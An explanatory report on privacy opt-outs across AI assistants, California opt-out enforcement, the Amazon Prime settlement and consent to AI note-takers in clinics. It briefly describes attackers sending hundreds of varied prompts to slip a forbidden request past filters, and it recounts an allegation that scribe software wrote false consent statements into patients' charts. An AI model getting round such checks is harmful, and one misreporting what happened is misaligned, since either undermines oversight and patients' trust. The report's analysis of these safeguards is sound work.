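An assistant can also log how a person works. For another prototype, Kochar and colleagues imagined someone using a writing assistant to polish an email to their manager about a raise. The person deletes a sentence about treatment costs, spends 42 seconds on the line about salary and rewrites the opening three times. Without a privacy preference, the assistant keeps the draft, the record of these edits and whatever it infers from both.

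A person who deletes a sentence before sending an email has decided not to share it, and few people would expect the assistant to keep it. The prototype could block each of the three kinds of data separately. With all three blocked, the user received the same polished email, so the tracking was unnecessary for the task, at least in this demonstration.

### Monitoring that no setting turns off

AI companies store prompts to detect abuse, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack. For this purpose, Google keeps Gemini API developers' prompts, any additional context and the model's answers for 55 days, according to its *Additional usage policies*. Automated systems scan for violations, and authorized employees may read what the systems flag. Google doesn't train models on data it logs to detect abuse.

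The developer cannot switch off this logging. Google may approve a paying customer's project for "zero data retention", which means it removes the content and identifying details before writing the log entry. Even then, some features store data separately.

| What Google stores | For how long | How the developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, to detect abuse | 55 days | Get approval for zero data retention on a paid project |
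| Prompts and answers that use Google Search or Google Maps | 30 days | Don't use those features |
| A live conversation, so that it can resume after a break | Up to 24 hours | Leave session resumption off |
| Uploaded files | Until they expire or the developer deletes them | Delete them |

If a hospital gets approval for its assistant and then lets it search Google, patients' questions would still stay on Google's servers for a month. Patients can't change any of these arrangements, and they may not know that the assistant uses Gemini.

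### The safety case for having no opt-out

Anthropic has explained in more detail why it stores prompts. From June 9, 2026, it required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5, even for business customers with agreements under which it had kept none of their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one such attack, a person sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through.

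Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker sends 600 variations of a prompt over 20 days, six from each of 100 accounts. A system that deletes each prompt after checking it cannot connect them, but one that keeps prompts for 30 days can find that the 100 accounts have been sending nearly the same text. Letting users opt out of retention would ruin this method, because attackers would be among the first to do so.

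The argument is persuasive for storing some data for a while, but it doesn't show how long to keep the data or justify using the logs for anything else. In the example, keeping logs for 55 days would catch nothing that 30 days would miss, though it would help against a slower attack. Google doesn't explain on its policy page why it chose 55 days. If people can't opt out of storage, they depend on the company's promise not to train on the logs and on how well it protects them.

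Customers could refuse Anthropic's requirement only by giving up the models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Claude Fable 5 only to customers who had agreed to share data with Anthropic, and Google Cloud also required sharing. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic relaxed the requirement less than three months later, after business customers objected.

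Under the replacement, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for patterns in the logs, but they send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the replacement with more than 100 businesses, including large banks, and planned to offer it broadly in the fall of 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no retention.

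The new design suggests that detecting slow attacks requires stored data, but that someone other than the AI company can store it. OpenAI has announced its own system that monitors for misuse without keeping customers' prompts, according to CX Today.

Sending the warnings to the customer helps when someone has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but it works badly if the customer is the attacker. That is a fair reason to offer the arrangement only to established businesses. As a result, a bank with thousands of users can keep its own logs, while the teacher, on a personal Claude account, still can't refuse storage.

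### A tracker added in an update

A refusal or limited consent can also lose its effect when a company adds new features. Kochar and colleagues built a productivity assistant to test a way of preventing this. In their scenario, an imagined user signs up and agrees to let the assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, the platform adds two tools in an update without asking the user. One can send emails, and the other, called "behavior_tracker", runs in the background and collects data on what the user does.

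Without any protection, the assistant can use both tools as soon as the update arrives, as if the original consent covered them. This resembles Google's 2025 change to how Gemini works with calls and messages.

To protect the user, the prototype checks every tool call in advance against a dated version of what the user agreed to, listed by category.

1. At sign-up, the software records two categories, file access and web search.
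2. After the update, the assistant tries to call the behavior tracker, which belongs to the category of analytics.
3. The check finds no analytics in the user's record and blocks the call.
4. The tracker stays off until the user approves it. If the user declines it, the assistant can go on reading files and searching as before.

The email tool goes through the same steps, so the user can accept it and refuse the tracker. An update therefore can't extend the user's consent from one thing to another.

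The check depends on accurate categories. A tracker labeled "file access" would pass, and the company that benefits from the tracker would probably also choose the label. The check also wouldn't apply to tracking code built into the app if that code never went through a tool call. An outside body could set the categories and inspect the code, but the company would have to give it access.

Frequent updates would also mean frequent questions. Someone whose assistant gained a new kind of tool every month would have to answer 12 times a year, and might start approving everything without reading. Kochar and colleagues recognize that too many controls could recreate the problem of cookie banners. They recommend studies with real users but haven't yet run any on these prototypes.

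### A refusal passed along a chain

When an agent works with other companies' services, a refusal has to reach each company. In another prototype, a user who doesn't want to be tracked asks an agent to research the iPhone 17 on eight technology news sites. The agent sends its questions to all eight at once, through software run by the AI model's provider.

The prototype sends the user's refusal with each question as a Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal. The two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other have no field for privacy preferences, so the researchers put the signal in a field for extra information. A site that isn't looking for it there would presumably ignore it.

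Each site then decides whether to log the question. In California, GPC has legal force over the sale and sharing of data, so a site that logs a question only for its own use may not be breaking any rule. In the prototype, the sites that honored the signal stopped logging.

The AI provider's own log was basically unchanged and still showed which sites the agent had contacted, in what order and with what questions. Without the refusal, the eight sites and the provider each keep a set of records. If all eight sites obey, only the provider's set remains, but it is the most revealing of the nine. One site's records show only that somebody asked about the phone's battery, while the provider can see the entire search and may know whose account it came from.

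Likewise, if the user asked about a rare disease on eight medical sites, the refusal could stop all eight from keeping a record and still leave the agent's provider with the whole list of questions. The agent attaches the signal only to the calls it sends to the sites, so the provider would have to apply the refusal to its own log as well.

Providers may have a reason to keep some records, because a list of the services an agent has contacted helps detect an agent that is attacking websites. Google already separates the logs that developers control from those it keeps for abuse monitoring. A provider could separate its logs in the same way, deleting the ordinary log when the task ends and keeping a second one for a fixed period, solely to detect abuse. It would need to tell users about the second log, because someone who has watched eight sites obey a refusal would otherwise assume that no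 record was left.

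## California's enforcement of opt-outs from data sales

The privacy signal that the prototype agent passed to eight technology sites was designed for ordinary web browsing. California requires businesses to obey the signal when people browse their sites, and has fined several that didn't. These cases are a useful comparison for AI opt-outs because outsiders can check whether a company obeys a refusal of data sales. If the teacher from the earlier examples tells an online shoe shop not to sell her data and its page still sends a record of her visit to an advertising company, a tester can see that record leave her browser. Traffic audits like this can't show whether OpenAI trains on her chats.

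Testers can still check part of a chatbot company's behavior in the same way. According to Kochar and colleagues, trackers now run inside chatbot services and pass prompts, chat titles and links to conversations to companies that depend on advertising. But a chatbot company can also send data from its own servers, which a tester watching the browser would miss.

### One signal for every site

Global Privacy Control (GPC) lets a person opt out through one browser setting or extension instead of finding and using the opt-out link on each site. The browser then adds the signal "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request it sends. A shop's page often contains code from several advertising companies, which receive the signal too. The shop's software can read the signal and should leave out any tracker that would sell or share the visitor's data.

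An opt-out can apply beyond the browser that sent it. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), if the teacher is signed in to the shop when her laptop sends the signal, the shop must also apply the opt-out to her account and to any offline sale of her data. If she later signs in on a phone that doesn't send the signal, the shop can't treat the missing signal as consent to sell her data. If she never signs in and the shop can't tell who she is, the opt-out covers only the laptop's browser and any profile attached to it.

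Two earlier attempts failed, which Kochar and colleagues blame on a lack of enforcement. The Platform for Privacy Preferences let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read, and Do Not Track was a browser signal much like GPC. Do Not Track depended on companies regulating themselves, and most could ignore it without consequences. Microsoft's 2012 decision to turn it on by default in Internet Explorer gave advertisers an argument for ignoring it, because a default setting doesn't show that the user chose it.

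California gave Global Privacy Control (GPC) legal force and made that argument harder to make. A signal counts if the settings or public description of the tool that sends it make clear that using the signal opts people out of data sales.

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Opt Me Out Act, which requires browsers to include a setting that sends such a signal, according to ZwillGen's *CPPA Tills New Ground with Subpoena Enforcement in Tractor Supply Settlement*. The law takes effect in January 2027. Users will have to turn the setting on themselves, and the experiments on defaults suggest that many people who would like to refuse never will. A browser that asked everyone during setup would reach far more of them.

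CalPrivacy (2026), the state's privacy agency, proposed further rules on December 4 that would name GPC as a valid signal and require businesses to honor it before they load trackers used for selling or sharing data. A site that checks for the signal even a second after loading its trackers may already have sent the data. The public can comment until January 20, 2027.

### What the audits measured

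*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a crawl of 11,708 websites to see how they responded to GPC. The crawl checked what sites recorded about a refusal, whereas some other audits check what sites do afterwards. It read four places where sites store or announce a visitor's opt-out status, such as a cookie set by a common type of consent banner. Sebastian Zimmeck, one of the researchers, also worked on the audit of 30 AI products.

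| Crawl | Selling or sharing sites with at least one record | Sites where every record showed the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3,226 | 1,411 (44%) |
| February 2024 | 3,402 | 1,473 (43%) |
| April 2024 | 3,566 | 1,620 (45%) |

Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had any of the four records, so the percentages don't cover the rest. The records also don't show whether a site obeyed the opt-out, since it can write "opted out" in a cookie and send the data anyway. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023), an earlier study of California opt-outs, calls one of the records an imperfect reflection of what websites do. Of the five steps, this audit therefore tests recording.

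Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization, worked with researchers from Wesleyan University, where Zimmeck works, to check 40 online retailers for retargeted ads, which follow people to other websites after they visit a shop. *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws* reports that 12 of the retailers, or 30%, appeared to serve such ads despite receiving GPC requests. The other 28 may not all have complied, because a shop can share someone's data without the tester seeing an ad.

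The audit firm webXray, run by a former Google privacy engineer, found much more tracking in 2026. *Google, Meta, Microsoft systems fail to honor opt-out signals, audit says* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that the firm counted more than 124,000 advertising cookies set on popular websites despite GPC. The firm wrote that its findings could point to "industrial-scale noncompliance". CalPrivacy's executive director, Tom Kemp, declined to comment on the findings but welcomed the attention to opt-out rights, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026).

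webXray sells its tools to lawyers looking for privacy violations and to businesses checking their own compliance, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out, so it benefits from alarming results. A cookie is also weaker evidence than a sale. It lets a company recognize the browser again, but the company might use it to count visitors or detect fraud. Each of the 124,000 would need a closer look before anyone could call it a violation.

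Many sites may not offer an opt-out. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Feamster and colleagues, 2024) found a significant number of websites that were subject to the law but had no opt-out method. *PrivAudit* (2026) used software to check 1,000 popular sites and detected a California opt-out on 28%. The share without one probably overstates the problem, since some of those sites may not sell data or may be too small for the law to apply.

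Kochar and colleagues describe compliance with GPC as improving steadily but slowly. The three crawls are only weak evidence of this, because a rise of one or two percentage points in four months could easily be noise. The crawls also ended in April 2024, before most of California's penalties, so they can't show whether fines work. Crawling the same sites again now would be the obvious test.

### Where five companies failed

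The attorney general and CalPrivacy enforce California's privacy law. The attorney general brought the cases against Healthline and Disney, and CalPrivacy brought the other three in the table. All five companies settled, so no trial tested the allegations.

| Company | Penalty | Steps that failed | Main changes ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, March 2025 | $632,500 | Found | A simpler request process, reviewed by a specialist in interface design |
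| Todd Snyder, May 2025 | $345,178 | Found, recorded | No identity checks for opt-outs; continued monitoring of the opt-out tools |
| Healthline, July 2025 | $1.55 million | Obeyed | Working opt-outs; no sharing of article titles that link a reader to a diagnosis |
| Tractor Supply, September 2025 | $1.35 million | Recorded, obeyed | Working GPC; a scan of its sites for trackers at least every quarter |
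| Disney, February 2026 | $2.75 million | Offered, recorded | One opt-out for all its streaming services; regular reports to the state |

Disney had no opt-out inside some of its apps and sent people to a web form that did not stop data sales from those apps, according to The Record. The games company Jam City, which settled a separate case for $1.4 million, did not offer a proper opt-out in any of its 21 apps. The California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) lists the Jam City settlement among the state's recent actions.

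Honda demanded too much personal information from people who wanted to stop it selling their data, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025). The National Law Review reports that Honda's cookie tool also took two steps to refuse and one click to accept. The menswear retailer Todd Snyder also made people verify their identity. California bans identity checks for opt-outs from data sales, where an impostor could do little harm, but allows them when someone asks to see or delete data, because an impostor could steal or destroy it.

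For 40 days from late 2023, the cookie settings banner on Todd Snyder's website vanished as soon as people opened it, and the site ignored Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals. CalPrivacy faulted the retailer for using another company's privacy software without knowing its limitations or checking that it worked, according to Kelley Drye's *California Privacy Agency Continues Enforcement Spree with Todd Snyder Settlement*. Disney honored a GPC signal only on the device that sent it. The lawyer Daniel Goldberg, quoted in IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*, says the state's view is that if a company can recognize a person across its services for advertising, it should be able to apply their opt-out across those services too.

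Healthline publishes health articles with titles such as "You've Been Newly Diagnosed with MS. What's Next?" State investigators refused tracking on its site using the opt-out link, the cookie banner and Global Privacy Control (GPC), but saw 82 advertising trackers still running, according to Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* (2025). Healthline was also still passing on the titles of the articles that people read. Tractor Supply, a chain of rural supply stores, still shared the data of people who used its "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link, and did not recognize GPC until July 2024, according to Parker Poe (2025).

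None of the five cases depended on whether a refusal lasted. A regulator can find a broken opt-out button in a single visit, but would need to return over several months to see whether a site stops honoring a refusal. Disney's settlement comes closest to addressing this by requiring the company to report every 60 days until it complies and then once a year for three years, according to Willkie (2026).

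Most of these failures look more like neglect than deliberate disregard. Healthline assumed, without checking, that its advertising partners had agreed to an industry contract protecting readers' data. An AI company could make the same mistake with a contractor that labels its chats. The result for the person who refused is the same whether or not the failure was deliberate, so regulators have good reason to order tests as well as fines.

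### The cases of November 2026

More than a year after the Todd Snyder case, CalPrivacy was still finding similar defects. Federal Express's web form didn't cover online trackers, the cookie controls meant to cover them didn't work, and the company didn't respond properly to GPC. It agreed to pay $2.975 million (CalPrivacy, *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026). At Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, the agency found that clicking "Decline All" set off a Meta tracker. Polaris settled for $910,986 (De La Torre, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, 2026).

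The car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million over ignored opt-out signals and needless steps in its opt-out process. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) describes an unusually detailed order, which requires Hertz to test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and phones, on both the live site and the test version. When Hertz publishes figures on privacy requests, it must also state how many opt-outs arrived through browser signals.

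The clothing retailer Filson had to stop all device-based sales of Californians' data to advertising technology companies until it could certify that it complied. The agency fined Filson only $217,987 because the company showed that it couldn't pay millions. For a company that relies on targeted ads, the halt may well cost more than the fine.

Fines depend heavily on how many people the regulator counts. Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* reports that Honda's fine included $382,500 for 153 consumers, at the ordinary maximum of $2,500 each. At that rate, a broken opt-out button that affected 100,000 people would lead to a $250 million fine, far more than any company in these cases paid. Disney's $2.75 million fine equals roughly 15 minutes of its revenue. Goldberg argues that the penalty was small compared with the cost of responding to the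 investigation and fixing the systems. That is probably true, but most of that cost was for work the law required anyway.

### Amazon and Prime

The largest dark-pattern case in the United States concerned a paid subscription, Amazon Prime. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The settlement consisted of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The total is nearly 400 times the combined penalties in the five California cases above.

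The FTC alleged that Amazon's checkout pages steered shoppers into Prime without their clear consent, and that the company deliberately made cancelling difficult. The cancellation process, which employees called "Iliad" after Homer's long poem, took people through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

The case rested largely on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. A seller must clearly disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. To win a civil penalty, the FTC also had to prove that Amazon knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law.

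Internal documents were important for that last point. The FTC quoted one in which an employee described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". Shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. A jury was to decide the remaining issues, but Amazon settled within days of the trial's start. It did not admit wrongdoing and maintained that it had always followed the law.

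Under the settlement, Amazon must show a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel as easily as they joined. An independent supervisor checks that Amazon complies.

The subscription law wouldn't help someone who misread a training switch, because the switch doesn't charge them anything. The FTC would have to use its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, under which a first offense usually brings no civil penalty. The Amazon case is still a useful guide to evidence. The experiments on dark patterns measured how much a design changes people's choices, but the FTC could also show what Amazon's staff knew about their own design. An AI company that tests two versions of its training screen would have similar records.

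### Opting out of automated decisions

California has also created a right to refuse some decisions that software makes about people. CalPrivacy completed the rules in 2025, and businesses that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

The right applies when software replaces, or largely replaces, human judgment in a decision about lending or other financial services, housing, education, work or health care. It doesn't cover choosing which ad to show someone. The rules also don't apply if a person who understands the software's output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

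If the teacher applies for an apartment and a large property company uses software to accept or reject tenants, the company has to tell her beforehand and let her opt out, unless an exception applies.

The widest exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. If the property company does this, it doesn't have to offer an opt-out. An appeal protects the applicant less than an opt-out would, because the software has already rejected her and the apartment may be gone by the time someone reviews the case. Other exceptions cover admissions, hiring, assigning work and setting pay. They apply if the business uses the software only for that purpose, and if the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many employers will probably rely on these exceptions.

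An earlier draft would have given Californians a right to refuse the use of their personal information to train certain AI systems, including large language models. CalPrivacy dropped this provision in 2025 after businesses and state politicians objected that the draft was too broad. If the agency had kept it, it would now need a way to check training opt-outs.

### How a regulator could test a training switch

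A regulator could do this with the company's records and some accounts of its own.

1. Investigators open accounts, turn training off on half of them, and type distinctive invented sentences into all of them.
2. They check the company's stored choice for each account.
3. After the company has assembled its next training set, they search that set for the invented sentences.
4. They compare the full list of accounts that have refused with the accounts that supplied the training conversations.

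Searching the data directly avoids the guesswork of membership inference tests. The accounts with training on are a check on whether the search works, because it should find some of their sentences.

A test with too few planted chats can miss a company that ignores the switch. Suppose the company trains on one in every 100 chats, including those from accounts that refused. With 100 chats planted in those accounts, there is a 37% chance that none would appear in the training set, so finding none would be weak evidence that it obeys the switch. With 1,000, the chance falls below one in 20,000.

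The fourth check covers real users, but it works only if investigators can still link conversations to accounts. Companies often remove those links before training, so investigators would have to make the comparison before that happens. They would also need to exclude the exceptions that the company has disclosed, such as chats on which someone pressed thumbs-up, and check copies held by contractors.

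CalPrivacy can subpoena records, as it did with Tractor Supply. Its rules on data sales don't appear to cover a company that trains on its own users' chats, but California can also act against false promises, as the attorney general did in the Healthline case. Healthline told people in a banner that unticking a box would turn off tracking cookies, but it didn't. A switch for opting out of AI training that had no effect would be much the same kind of deception.

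No regulator appears to have published a test like this of a chatbot's training switch. The FTC has come closest in two older cases. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had told users that its photo app wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on. For most users, it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The company had trained models on faces from users' photos, and the FTC made it delete those models.

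The second case, in 2023, concerned Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept written transcripts of children's recordings after parents asked it to delete the recordings, and that it had kept children's recordings for years to help improve Alexa. Amazon paid $25 million. The order also barred it from creating or improving its products with voice data that people had asked it to delete.

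## Consent to AI note-takers in clinics

A patient's refusal of an AI note-taker depends on a busy clinician mentioning the recorder, waiting for an answer and keeping the recorder off if the patient says no. This often has to happen within the first half-minute of an appointment.

An AI note-taker, also called an ambient scribe, records a consultation through a phone or computer, turns the speech into text and drafts a note. The clinician has to check and correct the note before adding it to the patient's record. About 30% of American doctors use these tools, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* In Australia, nearly half of general practitioners (GPs) do, according to Digital Rights Watch's *New report finds AI scribe industry operating with no meaningful oversight* (2026), which cites the GPs' professional college.

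### Street-level bureaucracy

In a clinic, the clinician handles nearly all of the five steps, whereas OpenAI's software handles most of them for ChatGPT's training switch. The clinician has to tell the patient about the scribe and their right to refuse it, write down the answer, keep the recorder off if the patient refuses, and remember the refusal at the next visit.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky described this kind of job in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, which covers teachers, police officers, social workers and others who apply public rules to people face to face. They have more cases than they have time for, and their managers can't watch every encounter, so they develop routines to manage the work. Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy, because they are what people experience.

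The idea applies to clinicians as well as airport staff, even though many American doctors work for private organizations. A hospital may require its doctors to explain the scribe and respect every refusal. But if a doctor who sees 20 patients a day says only "I've got my helper on today, so let's get started", the consent policy for those patients is, in practice, to begin without explaining the scribe or asking permission.

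### How clinics ask

| Method | What a patient has to do to refuse | What the clinic has on record |
|---|---|---|
| A poster in the waiting room | Read it, then raise the subject with the clinician | Usually nothing |
| A line in the intake form | Notice it among the other terms and object before signing | One signature for everything |
| A spoken question | Say no to the clinician | Whatever the clinician writes down |
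| A prefilled phrase in the note | The phrase gives the patient no chance to refuse | A statement that the patient agreed |

In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) studied consent at a New York medical center and reviewed what American health care organizations had published about how they obtain it. Spoken approval during the visit was the most common method, followed by written forms. The companies that sell AI scribes mostly left consent to the hospitals.

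Consent practices vary even within San Diego. After a patient sued the hospital group Sharp HealthCare there in November 2025, Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* described what other local providers do. UC San Diego Health requires written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Kaiser Permanente expects staff to ask patients and anyone accompanying them. Scripps Health declined to discuss whether it uses an AI scribe.

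### The rules in England and the United States

In England, clinicians don't need explicit consent to use an AI scribe for a patient's own care, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. They can rely on implied consent, treating a patient who knows about the scribe and doesn't object as having agreed, so the system is an opt-out. Clinicians must tell patients about the scribe at the start of the session and can't use it if a patient refuses. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) dates these rules to April 2026.

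A patient's refusal of an AI scribe rests on the duty of confidentiality. A health service can't override it, whereas with compelling grounds it could override a data protection objection, the kind Meta's European users can send. The refusal covers only future use. If the teacher from the earlier examples notices the recorder ten minutes into an appointment and refuses it, her doctor has to turn it off, but she also needs a data protection objection to challenge the storage of those ten minutes.

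NHS England also supplies a script for clinicians. It covers the recording, the doctor's check of the notes and the deletion of the audio, but leaves out that the patient can say no. Abridge, the American company whose scribe Sharp uses, suggests a script that ends with "Is that okay with you?" Neither script mentions that an outside company may receive the recording.

The United States has no single rule on consent to AI note-takers. Federal health privacy law generally lets a clinic share patient information with a contractor working on its behalf. Federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees, so the doctor's agreement can be enough. Some states are stricter, including California, which requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

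*Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI scribes in several countries, found that regulators set out how to notify patients more consistently than how to obtain their consent. An Australian commission, for example, accepts posters and registration forms as disclosure, while the Canadian province of Saskatchewan expects clinics to have a procedure for express written consent. The study also notes that the guidance doesn't fully settle who does the extra work when a patient refuses. NHS England partly answers this by telling organizations to make sure clinicians are prepared to write their own summaries.

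### What patients agree to when they know more

Lawrence and colleagues observed and interviewed 18 clinicians at NYU Langone Health who had tried an AI scribe, and surveyed 103 patients who reported the use of one at an appointment. After a brief explanation of the tool, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to it. After a fuller explanation that covered its AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed.

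The same survey gives a reason to doubt the first figure. Of the 103 patients, 61 did not want the company that makes the scribe to have their data. At least 42 of those 61 must have been among the 84 who agreed after the brief explanation (84 + 61 − 103 = 42), even though the tool normally sends patients' data to that company.

The patients answered in an app, for $30, with no doctor waiting. Most had a college degree, and all spoke English. The two explanations also differed in several ways, so the study can't show whether storage, the companies or the AI features put people off. Its finding that detail matters is more reliable than its exact percentages.

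With the scribe running, about a third of patients would also censor themselves on mental health, 41% on sexual health and 51% on illicit activity. A patient who doesn't want to refuse outright can protect herself by leaving things out, without the doctor knowing.

### Why refusals are so rare

| Setting | How patients learned of the scribe | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| New York survey | Brief written explanation | 18% |
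| New York survey | Fuller written explanation | 45% |
| Kaiser Permanente, more than 2.5 million uses | Signs or a spoken explanation | Under 0.5% |
| 89 British GPs who routinely ask | Not specified | 10% or fewer, according to 79 of them |

The Kaiser figure comes from an evaluation by Tierney and colleagues, which Lawrence and colleagues cite. The British figure is based on GPs' own estimates in an August 2025 survey of 1,003 GPs, reported in *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026).

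Some of the gap is probably real acceptance. People trust their own doctor more than a description in an app, and several patients in New York gave that as their reason for agreeing. But patients who miss the sign can't refuse, so the number of refusals at Kaiser doesn't show how many patients were happy with the note-taker and how many didn't know about it. One New York physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?", suggesting that some patients may also agree because refusing in person is uncomfortable.

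Clinicians also affect the figures by choosing whom to ask. Some in New York relied on a "gut feeling" to spot patients who wouldn't like the scribe and didn't use it with them. This is considerate, but it leaves likely refusers out of the count and doesn't help patients whose doctor guesses wrong.

Of the 141 GPs in the British survey who used a scribe, 52 did not routinely ask for consent. One compared the scribe to the Dictaphone she had always used for referral letters without asking patients. Another relied on notices around the practice, on consulting room doors and on desks. Both answers predate the April 2026 rules, which still allow doctors not to ask but require them to tell the patient in person, so notices alone are not enough.

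Asking for consent also takes time that doctors feel they don't have. Huang, Jelich and colleagues interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), and 15 described introducing the scribe and getting consent as a burden. Doctors found this hardest when a patient had come about something sensitive, which is also when patients most need the choice.

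Patients who refuse an AI scribe can lose the appointment. Digital Rights Watch reports that a psychiatrist in Melbourne turned away new patients who would not let an AI scribe record their sessions. In England, clinicians should explain that refusing may mean less time with the patient or less structured notes. A patient who hears this from the person about to treat her could easily take it as a warning, even if it is true. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England does ask organizations to monitor whether any groups of patients hesitate to seek care because they oppose scribes.

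### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

Sharp HealthCare began using Abridge's scribe in April 2025. Jose Saucedo, who had an appointment at a Sharp clinic that July, alleges that nobody told him he was being recorded. He found out when he read his medical notes, as de Marco reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025). According to his complaint, Abridge's software automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when this had not happened.

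Saucedo alleges that when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologized, acknowledged the recording and said the file could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. He wants to represent other patients in a class action and estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 people. He is asking for damages, corrected records and a court order against using the scribe without proper consent. California law allows $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would total $500 million, far above any of the state's fines for ignored browser signals.

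Sharp replied that patient safety and privacy are its "top priorities at all times" and that it could not comment on pending litigation. Abridge did not respond to Sisson's questions, though it urges clinicians on its customer support pages to follow their organization's consent rules. The case was still open in the spring of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations since.

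If the allegation about the notes is correct, the recording step failed because the software entered consent by default. If a doctor asked only 18 of 20 patients, for example, all 20 notes would still record consent, and an auditor or manager reading them could not tell that two patients were never asked. A better form would start blank and make the clinician choose between "agreed", "refused" and "not asked".

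The audio could help settle a dispute over consent, for example if it captures a patient asking halfway through what the phone on the desk is for, but patients may be unable to get it. A judge in Washington State ruled that patients have no right to exam-room recordings and likened the audio to handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Patients in England can request a copy while the recording exists, but clinics may delete it once the doctor has approved the summary.

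Other patients have since sued. In *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), three patients accuse Sutter Health and MemorialCare, also in California, of recording visits without meaningful consent. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania class action based on that state's wiretapping law. An Ohio lawsuit alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

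The Ohio allegation concerns training, a second use that a patient could reasonably want to refuse separately. Sisson could not establish whether Abridge trains its models on its customers' recordings. A patient who agrees to a note-taker may still object to training, and the usual spoken question doesn't mention it.

### The price of a fuller conversation

Clinicians have good reasons to want AI scribes. American doctors spend about 2.3 hours on paperwork for every eight hours of patient care, according to the Oman Observer. In the British survey, 80% of scribe users said they spent less time on documentation. Several of the Toronto doctors could look at their patients more, and one found that her mental health patients felt "more heard". The physician Robert Wachter told Medical Economics (2026) that if his hospital turned the scribes off, "we might lose a fair number of doctors".

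These reports come mainly from people who chose to use the tool, and Wachter's is one executive's guess. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed clinicians in six American health systems before and after 30 days with Abridge and found less burnout afterwards, but the clinicians had volunteered. Still, so many users report the same relief that it is hard to dismiss.

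The example below uses invented times to compare three ways of asking. A doctor sees 20 patients a day, and the scribe saves two minutes of writing for each patient who agrees. A short question takes 15 seconds, and a full explanation takes 90 seconds. The agreement rates come from the New York survey.

| Method | Patients who agree | Minutes saved on notes | Minutes spent asking | Net minutes saved |
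|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question in the room | 16 | 32 | 5 | 27 |
| Full explanation by the doctor | 11 | 22 | 30 | −8 |
| Full explanation sent beforehand, short question in the room | 11 | 22 | 5 | 17 |

A doctor who gave every patient the full explanation would end the day behind, so busy doctors understandably don't. Sending the explanation in advance keeps most of the time the note-taker saves. This doctor would save ten minutes a day less than with the short question alone, but those minutes come from recording five patients who would have refused if they had known more. It is hard to see why the clinic should be entitled to that time.

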